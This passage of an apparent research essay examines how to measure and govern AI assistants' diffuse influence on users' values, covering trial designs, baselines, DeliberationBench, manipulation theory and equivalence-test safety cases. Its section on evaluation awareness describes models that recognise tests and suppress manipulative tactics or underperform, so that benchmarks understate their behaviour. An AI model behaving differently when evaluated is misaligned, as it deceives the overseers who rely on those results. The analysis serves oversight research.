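| Early and late release without random assignment | Did values change more where the release came first? | Depends on the number of places and how much they vary | Other events that affect only some places |
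| Random assignment of whole workplaces, schools or towns | What is the total effect when people around a user also have access? | 4,500 per side, in 90 groups of 50 | Too few groups; contact between groups |
| Survey of partners and friends of randomly assigned users | Does influence reach people who do not use the assistant? | Four times as many if spillover is half the direct effect | Friends who use assistants themselves |
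| Panel linked to usage records | Whose values change over the years, and do the changes last? | About 4,500 in total | People's reasons for using an assistant; refusal to link records |
| Simulated users | Which answers and questions should a human study test? | None | Characters who differ between conditions or never hold their assigned values |

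## When is a shared shift in values a harm?

Suppose one of these trials finds that people who used an assistant for six months give career slightly more weight than people who did not. That result would not show whether the shift was harmful. Schools, newspapers and friends also change what people value, and parents often choose a school because they hope it will. An assistant also cannot avoid emphasis, since any answer about the job offer has to put something first. To call the shift a harm, someone has to choose a baseline and explain why departing from it is bad.

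### The choice of comparison

An invented example shows how much the comparison matters. Researchers rate the weight people give career against the relationship on a scale from 0 to 100, and an assistant's users average 54 after six months.

| Compared with | Average there | Shift attributed to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The same people six months earlier | 50 | +4 |
| Similar people who used no AI | 53 | +1 |
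| Similar people who used web search | 56 | −2 |
| Similar people who used a different assistant | 54 | 0 |
| Similar people after informed discussion | 51 | +3 |

Every row describes the same users and the same assistant. Yet a critic could truthfully report a four-point shift toward career while the developer, just as truthfully, reports that its product moves people away from career.

People often have good reasons to change their values, so a shift away from their earlier values is not always a harm, even though comparing people with their earlier selves seems to respect them most. Someone whose parent falls ill may come to care more about family, and an assistant that helped them think it through would have done nothing wrong. Keeping people as they were is also a form of influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models assistants that learn a user's past values and pull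 the user back toward them. Measured against earlier values, such an assistant could appear to have no effect because it was preventing change. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that rewarding models for leaving views unchanged might stop people from changing their minds even when they want to.

A comparison group without AI shows what difference the assistant makes. Some people in that group have nobody to ask for advice, while others ask friends and relatives, who may favor career even more than the assistant does. Replacing those friends and relatives with the assistant may be an improvement, but judging whether it is requires a view about how much weight career deserves.

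Web search and encyclopedias are familiar baselines that anyone can inspect. The experiment on historical summaries used Wikipedia as its baseline, so the shift it found was relative to Wikipedia, not to a neutral account. An encyclopedia contains little that is relevant to the job offer. A web search might return many pages by recruiters and few by people who stayed for a partner, so its results could be more slanted than the assistant's answers.

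The easiest comparison for a developer to run is with a different assistant. This would reveal a preference peculiar to one model, such as a new version suddenly favouring career, but not a preference that both models share.

Informed discussion is the only comparison in the table chosen because it seems a good way to form a view. The comparison is with what people would conclude if they had time, sound information and others to argue with. It's also the hardest to observe, because someone has to organize the discussion.

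### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the changes in opinion from four earlier deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 US participants. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, a random sample of citizens state their opinions on policy proposals. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, question competing experts, and state their opinions again. The four polls covered 65 proposals, of which 29 concerned US policy, such as taxing capital gains like wages, and 36 concerned how AI chatbots should behave.

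They then recruited 4,088 other Americans. Three-quarters discussed one of the 12 topics with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest talked to a model about travel. The models had no instruction to persuade. People in the discussion group talked for about ten minutes and rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after talking to a model with the average change in the deliberative poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations, and this association was statistically significant for both US policy (p = 0.02) and chatbot policy (p = 0.01). If the test was a simple one that treated the proposals as independent, those p-values would correspond to correlations of a little over 0.4, with 95% intervals from about 0.1 to 0.7, and the changes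 in the polls would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the changes after conversations. Proposals on the same topic may move together, and if the test allowed for this, the correlations would generally have to be stronger to give the same p-values. Noise in both sets of averages also makes the measured association weaker than the true one.

People who talked about travel showed no significant association, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered. But the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

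Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects". They argue that deliberative polls change minds mainly through information and reasons, in a process that people can accept without agreeing on which opinions should win. It is therefore somewhat reassuring if models move people in similar directions to the polls, and it would be a reason to investigate if a model moved them the opposite way.

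### What agreement with a deliberative poll can show

The result is evidence that, on these proposals, the models don't push people away from what informed discussion would favour. It is much weaker evidence that the models respect people's reasoning. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move users in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They say that a perfect correlation is not the goal, that developers should not train models to maximize the score, and that other tests should accompany this one.

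A correlation also can't detect a tilt that is the same on every question. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.1 points, and a model changes it by +0.9, +0.5 and +0.2. The two sets of changes correlate perfectly, although the model's change is 0.3 points higher on each proposal. If all three proposals favoured career, that extra 0.3 would be the kind of influence at issue here. Researchers would have to compare the sizes of the changes as well as their pattern.

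The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls on US policy but rose by about 0.1 after conversations with models, although that rise was not significantly larger than the control group's (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed in the conversations. On these topics, at least, a single conversation with a model did not make people's opinions more alike. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with their users more than people with opposing views would, but they did not test this explanation.

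Averages and spreads could match and still miss a difference, because neither changes when two people exchange positions, even though both have changed their minds. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this reshuffling by comparing how participants rank against one another before and after deliberation, and applies the measure to two online deliberative polls with 7,871 participants across 32 countries. A similar measure for conversations with models would show whether they reorder people's positions as much as discussion does.

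Kroner Dale and colleagues find it encouraging that the six models did not differ significantly overall in their influence. But with about 43 people per model on each topic, the study could easily have missed modest differences. If the models do have similar influence, that is reassuring only when the influence is good, because users could not escape a bad one by switching models.

The benchmark is hard to extend from policy opinions to values. A person may come to support wind power because they learn that it costs less than they thought, without changing what they care about. To study the job decision, researchers would have to run a new deliberation, perhaps with people who had moved for work and people who had refused to. Someone would then have to decide how many of each to invite and how much of the briefing to devote to salaries, which raises the problem of emphasis again. Hewitt and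 colleagues admit that experts can't prepare briefing materials from a neutral standpoint, and that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy.

The result would also have less authority. Citizens have to live under the same tax law, so there is a case for giving weight to what a representative group would conclude about it. But a couple can decide whether one partner should move without following the average view. If informed discussion moved most people toward favoring the relationship, someone who still put their career first would not be making a mistake.

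### Hidden influence and induced mistakes

Some philosophers think that whether a change in values is wrong depends on how it comes about, whatever its direction. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider the damage to a person's autonomy a deeper harm than any financial loss. The tilt toward career fits only part of their definition. It is covert, but it targets nobody, and it may not exploit a weakness, because it is often sensible to treat an adviser's emphasis as a clue to what matters.

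If secrecy is what makes the influence wrong, then disclosure should help. A developer could, for example, announce that its assistant discusses career first in 52% of answers. In the autocomplete experiments, however, warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect on their attitudes. Someone who objects to hidden influence must decide whether a published statistic is enough or whether people need to be able to notice the influence as it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a further objection to blaming secrecy, which is that guilt trips and nagging seem manipulative even though the target can see them plainly.

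Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, argues instead that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or, in his earlier work, too much attention to something less relevant to the choice. This account fits selective emphasis well. If an asker has plenty of money and a fragile relationship, an extra sentence on salary may draw their attention to the wrong thing. For an asker in debt, the same sentence may correct an oversight. Whether the tilt induces mistakes therefore depends on who receives it, so counting sentences isn't enough to tell.

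*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines a version of Noggle's account in which manipulation requires someone to influence another person intentionally. An unintended tilt would still not be manipulation on that version. Michael Klenk offers a looser standard, in which manipulation is influencing people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. A developer that never checked what its assistant emphasized might be manipulative by this standard, even if it preferred neither side.

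Patricia Greenspan argues that whether influence is wrong depends on the relationship between the two parties. Readers expect a business magazine to dwell on careers, but people who consult an assistant offered as a neutral thinking partner have been led to expect balance. On her view, the same emphasis on careers could be acceptable in the magazine and wrong in the assistant.

### Changes that people would endorse

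Another view is that influence is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, knowing how it came about. This explains why few people object to having learned honesty from a teacher. Sharma and colleagues used a similar standard when they checked whether users' judgments still reflected their "authentic values".

People reflect with the values they have now, so an asker who has come to care more about career will probably approve of having taken the job, and may approve of the advice for the same reason. Asking for their earlier opinion just repeats the comparison with earlier values. A better test might ask about the process and leave out the direction: would you accept an adviser that gave one side of this decision a little more space in nearly every answer, without telling you which side? People could answer before they knew whether the tilt suited them.

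Endorsement may not be enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. She might well be grateful, but it seems plausible that the friend should have used an open method if one was available. By the same reasoning, a developer that could easily remove a hidden tilt would have a reason to do so, even if most users were content with its effects.

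### Lost variety as a collective harm

A group could lose something even if each person endorses their own change. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but the collection of stories less diverse. Each writer had reason to be pleased. Similarly, every couple might be happy with the six-month trial, even though nobody then learns how more unusual arrangements would have worked.

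*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that homogenization harms minorities first, by erasing unusual ways of living from model outputs, and then harms everyone else. Each narrowing looks small, but over time people may find it harder to imagine alternatives or interpret their own experience. On this view, the loss falls on people who never used the assistant, including those not yet born, so present users' consent does not cancel it.

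The usual defense of convergence is that it can reflect better information. If people stop believing in a useless medicine, their beliefs become more alike, and nobody should regret that. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) accepts that sameness in a model's outputs is not a problem in itself, since making answers more accurate also reduces their variety, but considers it undesirable when it narrows the range of views people encounter. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) examines the conditions under which convergence is harmful. It simulates a community of researchers whose AI recommends the best performer's methods to everyone, and separately measures how well the researchers do and how long their methods stay different.

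The reply is strongest where there is a fact to discover. Couples might converge because the assistant told them something true and useful, such as how often employers allow a delayed start. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same facts in a different order, with those about the career first for one group and those about the partner first for the other. If the groups end up with different priorities, better information can't explain the difference. If both converge on the same answer, information is a more plausible explanation, although the choice of which facts to give them could also be responsible.

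Anyone who argues for preserving variety also has to specify which kind matters. Kirsten and colleagues point out that representing different groups does not guarantee diverse ideas. An assistant could report what typical people in 50 countries think about moving for work and still give the same two reasons for every country.

Protecting variety can leave some people worse off. If the six-month trial is the best advice for most couples, an assistant could keep arrangements diverse only by giving some of them worse advice, and those couples could fairly object that they never agreed to be part of an experiment. The assistant could avoid singling anyone out by describing several workable arrangements to everyone, but its answers would be longer and it would still have to put one arrangement first.

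## What could a safety case claim about value influence?

Someone has to choose what to compare an assistant's users with and how much difference to accept. A developer that publishes a safety case has to make both choices openly, because they become part of its claim.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts: a claim that something is acceptably safe in a particular setting, the developer's measurements as evidence, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. The argument includes the assumptions that a critic could attack. If engineers claim that a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries because a sample of its beams passed a load test, they have to explain why the other beams are like the ones they tested.

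AI developers often publish evidence and a claim with little argument connecting them. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) examines how a benchmark score becomes a claim about risk or readiness for release once a developer reports it in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi argues that outside readers should be able to follow each step from the evidence to the claim, and that otherwise they are left with "a summary of institutional judgement".

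Suppose a developer claims that its model does not distort users' values, and its evidence is that the model passed a manipulation benchmark. The argument needs at least three assumptions:

- the model behaves with users as it behaved in the test;
- the judge notices the tactics it is looking for;
- people's values change only through those tactics.

Evaluation awareness threatens the first assumption, and diffuse value influence contradicts the last. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) proposes a safety-case framework that relies on benchmarks to argue that a model is unable to manipulate people. But a model can mention salary before the partner in most of its answers without any skill at manipulation.

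### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

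The ability seems to have grown since. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes evaluation awareness as "much higher" in Google's newest model, but finds mixed evidence on whether it affects the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a subsection on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but its contents page lists no such subsection in the chapter on harmful manipulation.

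A model may recognize a test and behave no differently. If it does suppress manipulative tactics whenever it recognizes one, the benchmark will understate how often it uses them:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

If a model uses tactics in 2% of ordinary conversations but avoids them when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate would be 0.4%. If it recognized every test, the measured rate would be zero regardless of its rate in ordinary conversations.

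Developers can reduce this problem by building tests from real conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. They can also apply the same judge to a sample of real use, with privacy protections like those in Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, and compare the resulting rate with the benchmark's. If the rates match, the benchmark result probably describes how the model treats its users.

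None of this would detect the lean toward career in answers that give it an extra sentence. The assistant would accurately score zero both in the test and in ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness could also distort a corpus audit. A model that received 5,000 versions of the job question in one afternoon might detect the audit and give more balanced answers than usual. An auditor should therefore check whether answers to real users have the same balance.

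### What zero flags in 1,000 conversations can show

Suppose the judge flags no tactics in 1,000 conversations. If the true rate of flagged conversations were p, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a developer samples 1,000 conversations and none is flagged, it can say with 95% confidence that the flagged rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no flags would be about 5%. (The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations.) For an assistant that has a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 flagged conversations daily. The bound applies only to the kind of conversation sampled, so a test on simulated conversations doesn't bound the rate in ordinary use.

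The judge will miss some tactics. If it catches only a share s of the conversations that contain one, the bound on how often the model uses tactics is looser:

upper limit = 0.3% / s

If the judge catches only half of the cases, the upper limit is 0.6%. A judge of manipulative tactics should never flag an accurate answer that gives career an extra sentence, so s, the share it catches, is zero for that kind of influence, and the test sets no upper limit on it. Testing a million conversations would lower the limit on flagged tactics to 0.0003%, but would provide no more information about a lean toward career.

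### A claim that a study could refute

To say something about users' values, a developer needs a claim about people, such as this one:

*Over twelve months of ordinary use, model M moves no listed value by more than 0.05 standard deviations, relative to comparison C, in population P.*

Each term limits the claim. M is a particular version of the model. C might be people who keep the previous version or people who use no assistant, and the size of the shift can depend heavily on which group the developer picks. P might be adults in the United Kingdom, so the claim would not cover teenagers or people in India. The list could contain Schwartz's four higher-order values or all nineteen narrower ones. "Ordinary use" means participants ask what they like, as often as they like.

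The 0.05 is the equivalence margin, the largest effect that people agreed in advance to accept. The claim concerns averages, so an assistant that made people's values more alike without moving the average would satisfy it. To rule out homogenization, the developer would have to add that the standard deviation of each value stays within 5% of the comparison group's.

### Why a non-significant difference does not support the claim

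Suppose the developer compares 200 users with 200 people in the comparison group and finds a shift of 0.12 standard deviations toward personal focus, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.32. The difference is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes shifts six times as large as the margin, so a press release saying that the study found no effect would be misleading.

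Under this standard, a developer would benefit from running a weak study. If a model truly shifted a value by 0.15, a trial with 200 people per group would miss the shift about two times in three, and one with 50 per group would miss it nearly nine times in ten.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains an inference of this kind. Google had 610 people either talk to a model instructed to persuade them or read flashcards. In separate automated tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google reports no evidence that the increase made the model better at manipulating people, because the two models' effects on participants did not differ significantly.

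At most 421 people talked to each model, so for an outcome seen in about half of people, the margin of error on the difference between the models would be at least 7 percentage points. A modest increase in efficacy could easily have gone unnoticed. Google also reports that the results did not come near its alert thresholds, which is a separate and better reason for its conclusion.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers state a margin, here ±0.05, before they see the data, then calculate a 90% interval for the shift. The model passes only if the whole interval is within that margin. With fewer than about 2,160 people per group, the interval would be too wide for the model to pass, even if the measured shift were exactly zero.

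If the model truly has no effect, an 80% chance of passing requires this many people per group:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05²

This comes to about 6,900. The 1.645 means that a model whose true shift is as large as the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 1.282 gives a model with no true shift an 80% chance of passing. It is larger than the 0.84 in the earlier formulas because chance could push the estimate past the margin on either side. A model with a small but real shift needs a much larger study, because its shift is closer to the margin.

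| True shift | People per group, no baseline measure | People per group, baseline correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,900 | 2,500 |
| 0.02 | 13,700 | 4,900 |
| 0.03 | 30,900 | 11,100 |
| 0.04 | 123,700 | 44,500 |
| 0.05 | No sample is large enough | No sample is large enough |

A statistically significant shift can also be acceptable. With 100,000 people per group, a shift of 0.02 would be highly significant but well within the acceptable limit.

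### Errors that help the developer

Careless work hides effects, which makes an equivalence trial easier for the model to pass, whereas in most trials it makes researchers less likely to find the effect they hoped for. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, and the two groups' actual use of the assistant differs by only 60% of what the researchers intended, a true shift of 0.10 will appear as about 0.05. To correct for this, the researchers would have to halve the margin for the measured shift, which raises the required sample from 6,900 to about 27,000 people per group.

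They could also show that the trial could detect a shift. Drug researchers sometimes include a group that receives a treatment known to work, and distrust the trial if that group does not improve. A study of values could include a group that does the 30-minute exercise by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, which made people care more about others for at least four weeks. If the questionnaire did not detect that change a few weeks later, finding no change among the assistant's users would be weak evidence that their values had stayed the same.

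### Who should set the margin?

A shift of 0.05 would put about 200,000 more people above the old midpoint of a value in a population of ten million. Statistics can't settle whether that is acceptable. A developer has an incentive to choose a wide margin, because it makes the model more likely to pass and the study cheaper. A margin of 0.10 requires about 1,700 people per group, while 0.02 requires about 43,000.

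In medicine, regulators rather than manufacturers decide how closely the amount of a generic drug that reaches the bloodstream must match the original. No regulator has set such a margin for value influence. Until one does, a developer could ask an outside panel that includes users to choose the margin, then publish it before the trial begins. The panel would need the margin expressed in terms people can judge, such as one more person in fifty above the old midpoint.

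The panel would also have to consider what happens after the twelve months. If each year brought another shift of 0.05 in the same direction and none of it faded, the total would reach 0.25 after five years, even though no single year's shift exceeded the margin.

### Many values and many kinds of people

Researchers who search for an effect among nineteen values have to use a stricter significance level, because some value will probably appear to shift by chance. An equivalence claim about all nineteen needs no such correction, because the model passes only if every value passes, so testing more values makes a false pass less likely.

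A harmless model may fail. If each of nineteen tests has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is only about 1%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 13,900 people per group, or about 10,200 if only the four higher-order values are tested. These figures are approximate because the values are related. A developer might be tempted to list only the values it expects not to change, so whoever sets the margin should also choose which values are tested.

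An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a tenth of users shifted by 0.4 standard deviations and the rest didn't change, the average would move by 0.04, which is within the margin. That tenth may well include people who consult an assistant every evening about a failing relationship.

Testing ten subgroups to the same standard would take 6,900 people from each subgroup on each side of the trial, or 69,000 per side. A developer could instead name two or three subgroups in advance, such as heavy users and people under 25, and accept a wider margin for them. The safety case should then state that margin and make no claim about other subgroups. Finding no significant difference between subgroups would not be enough, for the same reason it is not enough for the whole population.

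### Evidence in stages

Developers replace their models in less time than a twelve-month trial takes. Even if a developer were willing to wait, before release it could not observe what happens when a model's users talk to one another, or when most of their friends use it too. The safety case for releasing a new model therefore can't include the full claim.

A shorter trial provides less reassurance than it may seem to. Suppose it shows that the shift after six weeks is at most 0.05. In the accumulation model, where each week adds the same push and people retain a fixed share of the existing effect, the largest shift that this result allows after a year depends on retention:

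| Retained from week to week | Largest shift after six weeks | Largest shift after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.43 |

To guarantee a shift of no more than 0.05 after a year, even if none of it faded, the six-week trial would have to rule out shifts larger than about 0.006. That would take more than 500,000 people per group.

A developer could instead build the case in stages, making a larger claim only as the evidence for it arrives.

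| Stage | Evidence | What the developer can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus audit, before release | Thousands of answers to realistic questions, compared with a stated reference | On these questions, order, emphasis and variety stay within stated limits | Whether people's values change |
| Short trial, before release | Volunteers assigned at random for several weeks, with an equivalence test | No listed value shifts by more than the margin in that time | Accumulation, spillover, people unlike the volunteers |
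| Limited release | A random group receives the model and another keeps the comparison version, with surveys over twelve months | The full claim, for that version, comparison and population | Later years, other populations, effects on people outside the study |
| Monitoring after general release | Repeated audits, and surveys of a small group that keeps the comparison version | The claim still holds, as long as no trigger has been reached | Influence that reaches the comparison group through other people |

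Passing one stage justifies only moving to the next. A good result from a corpus audit is a reason to begin a trial with volunteers, and a good result from a short trial is a reason for a limited release. If an audit finds a tilt toward career, the developer can correct it before anyone is exposed to it, which takes fewer resources than measuring its effect on people.

The audit also needs an equivalence test. Showing that career comes first in 48% to 52% of answers takes about 5,400 independent answers if the true rate is 50%. Finding no significant tilt in 200 answers would be very weak evidence that the rate is within that range.

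A trigger is a result that obliges the developer to act, and the safety case should state both the result and the action in advance. For example, the developer could audit 5,000 answers every week and promise to investigate if the share with career first leaves the range from 48% to 52%. If the true rate stayed at 50%, this trigger would go off by chance about once every four years. If the rate rose to 53%, the audit would catch it in the first week about 92% of the time. The developer could also set a trigger for the survey, and promise to restore the earlier version if the interval for any listed value lies wholly outside the margin.

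Monitoring also requires some people to keep the comparison version after the general release, so that the surveys still have a comparison group. These people go without the improved model, so the developer should ask for their consent and end the comparison if the version they are using turns out to be unsafe.

### What happens when the model changes?

A critic could object that the evidence will always be out of date. The developer may replace the model several times during a twelve-month study, so the safety case would describe a product that hardly anyone still uses.

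One reply is that the developer could audit the new version's answers after each update and begin a new trial only if the answers had changed by more than a stated amount. This works if an audit can predict effects on people, but researchers have not yet shown that it can. Two versions could give careers the same space in their answers but differ in warmth or in how much users trust them, and so influence people by different amounts.

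The developer could also make the claim about a year of the service, including updates, rather than about one version. This is probably what users care about most, but the developer cannot use it to predict the effect of next year's versions.

The developer needs to compare each new version with a fixed reference, such as a group that keeps the same old version or uses no assistant. If it compared each version only with the one before, ten successive versions could each move people 0.04 further and stay within the margin, but the tenth would move them 0.40 further than the original.

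Companies already have rules about when an update requires a new assessment, but those rules concern capabilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on severe risks, calls for a further assessment if a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. An update that made the assistant mention salary before the partner would not improve its score on any capability test. A safety case for value influence therefore needs its own rule for when to reassess, based on what the answers emphasize.

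### What companies and the EU now require

Google's framework covers harmful manipulation. A model meets the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional harm at a severe scale. Google labels the threshold exploratory and classes it as a misuse risk. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes it as a way to track capabilities that people could misuse.

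Diffuse value influence is outside this definition. It can happen without misuse, as when people ask an assistant about a job offer, and without substantially changing any single user's beliefs. The framework requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of its critical thresholds, so a small, widespread effect would never require one. The framework does leave less severe risks to Google's other safety practices.

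Google also explains that it does not recommend stricter security for models that reach the manipulation threshold, because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. This reasoning is weaker for diffuse influence, because slow harm gives people time to respond only if someone is measuring it.

Google's latest assessment of harmful manipulation, a chapter of about 15 pages in the Gemini 4 Argon report, is more extensive than the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's summary, which thezvi quotes, lists the capability thresholds that it cannot rule out the model approaching, and manipulation is not among them. According to thezvi, Google also monitors how far the model can be steered toward different viewpoints and values. This is closer to value influence, but it concerns what the model can be made to express, not what happens to its users.

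Other developers use similar categories. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

The EU AI Act's ban on certain manipulative practices covers unintended effects as well as deliberate ones. But it applies only to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that involve significant harm, so an accurate answer with an extra sentence on career would probably not qualify. Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with other parts of the Act. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the Code, like the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

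The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. It describes the risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, and mentions large populations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Those last two features fit diffuse influence well, but the word "strategic" does not, since a tilt toward career may have no strategy behind it. A developer could choose to assess unintended influence under the Code, but it could also cite the definition as a reason not to.

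OpenAI tracked persuasion as a severe risk in its Preparedness Framework until April 2025, when it removed the category and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models, but described the capability as too poorly understood to include in its commitments.

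*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied when asked to argue for things such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request. But a model that refuses to argue for extremism could still emphasize career to any degree in an answer that nobody asked to be persuasive.

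OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to addressing diffuse influence in their published rules for how models should behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis. But a habit of mentioning salary first might not break this rule, because it serves no agenda. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. An auditor could test answers against either document, but neither sets a threshold for an unacceptable shift in users' values.
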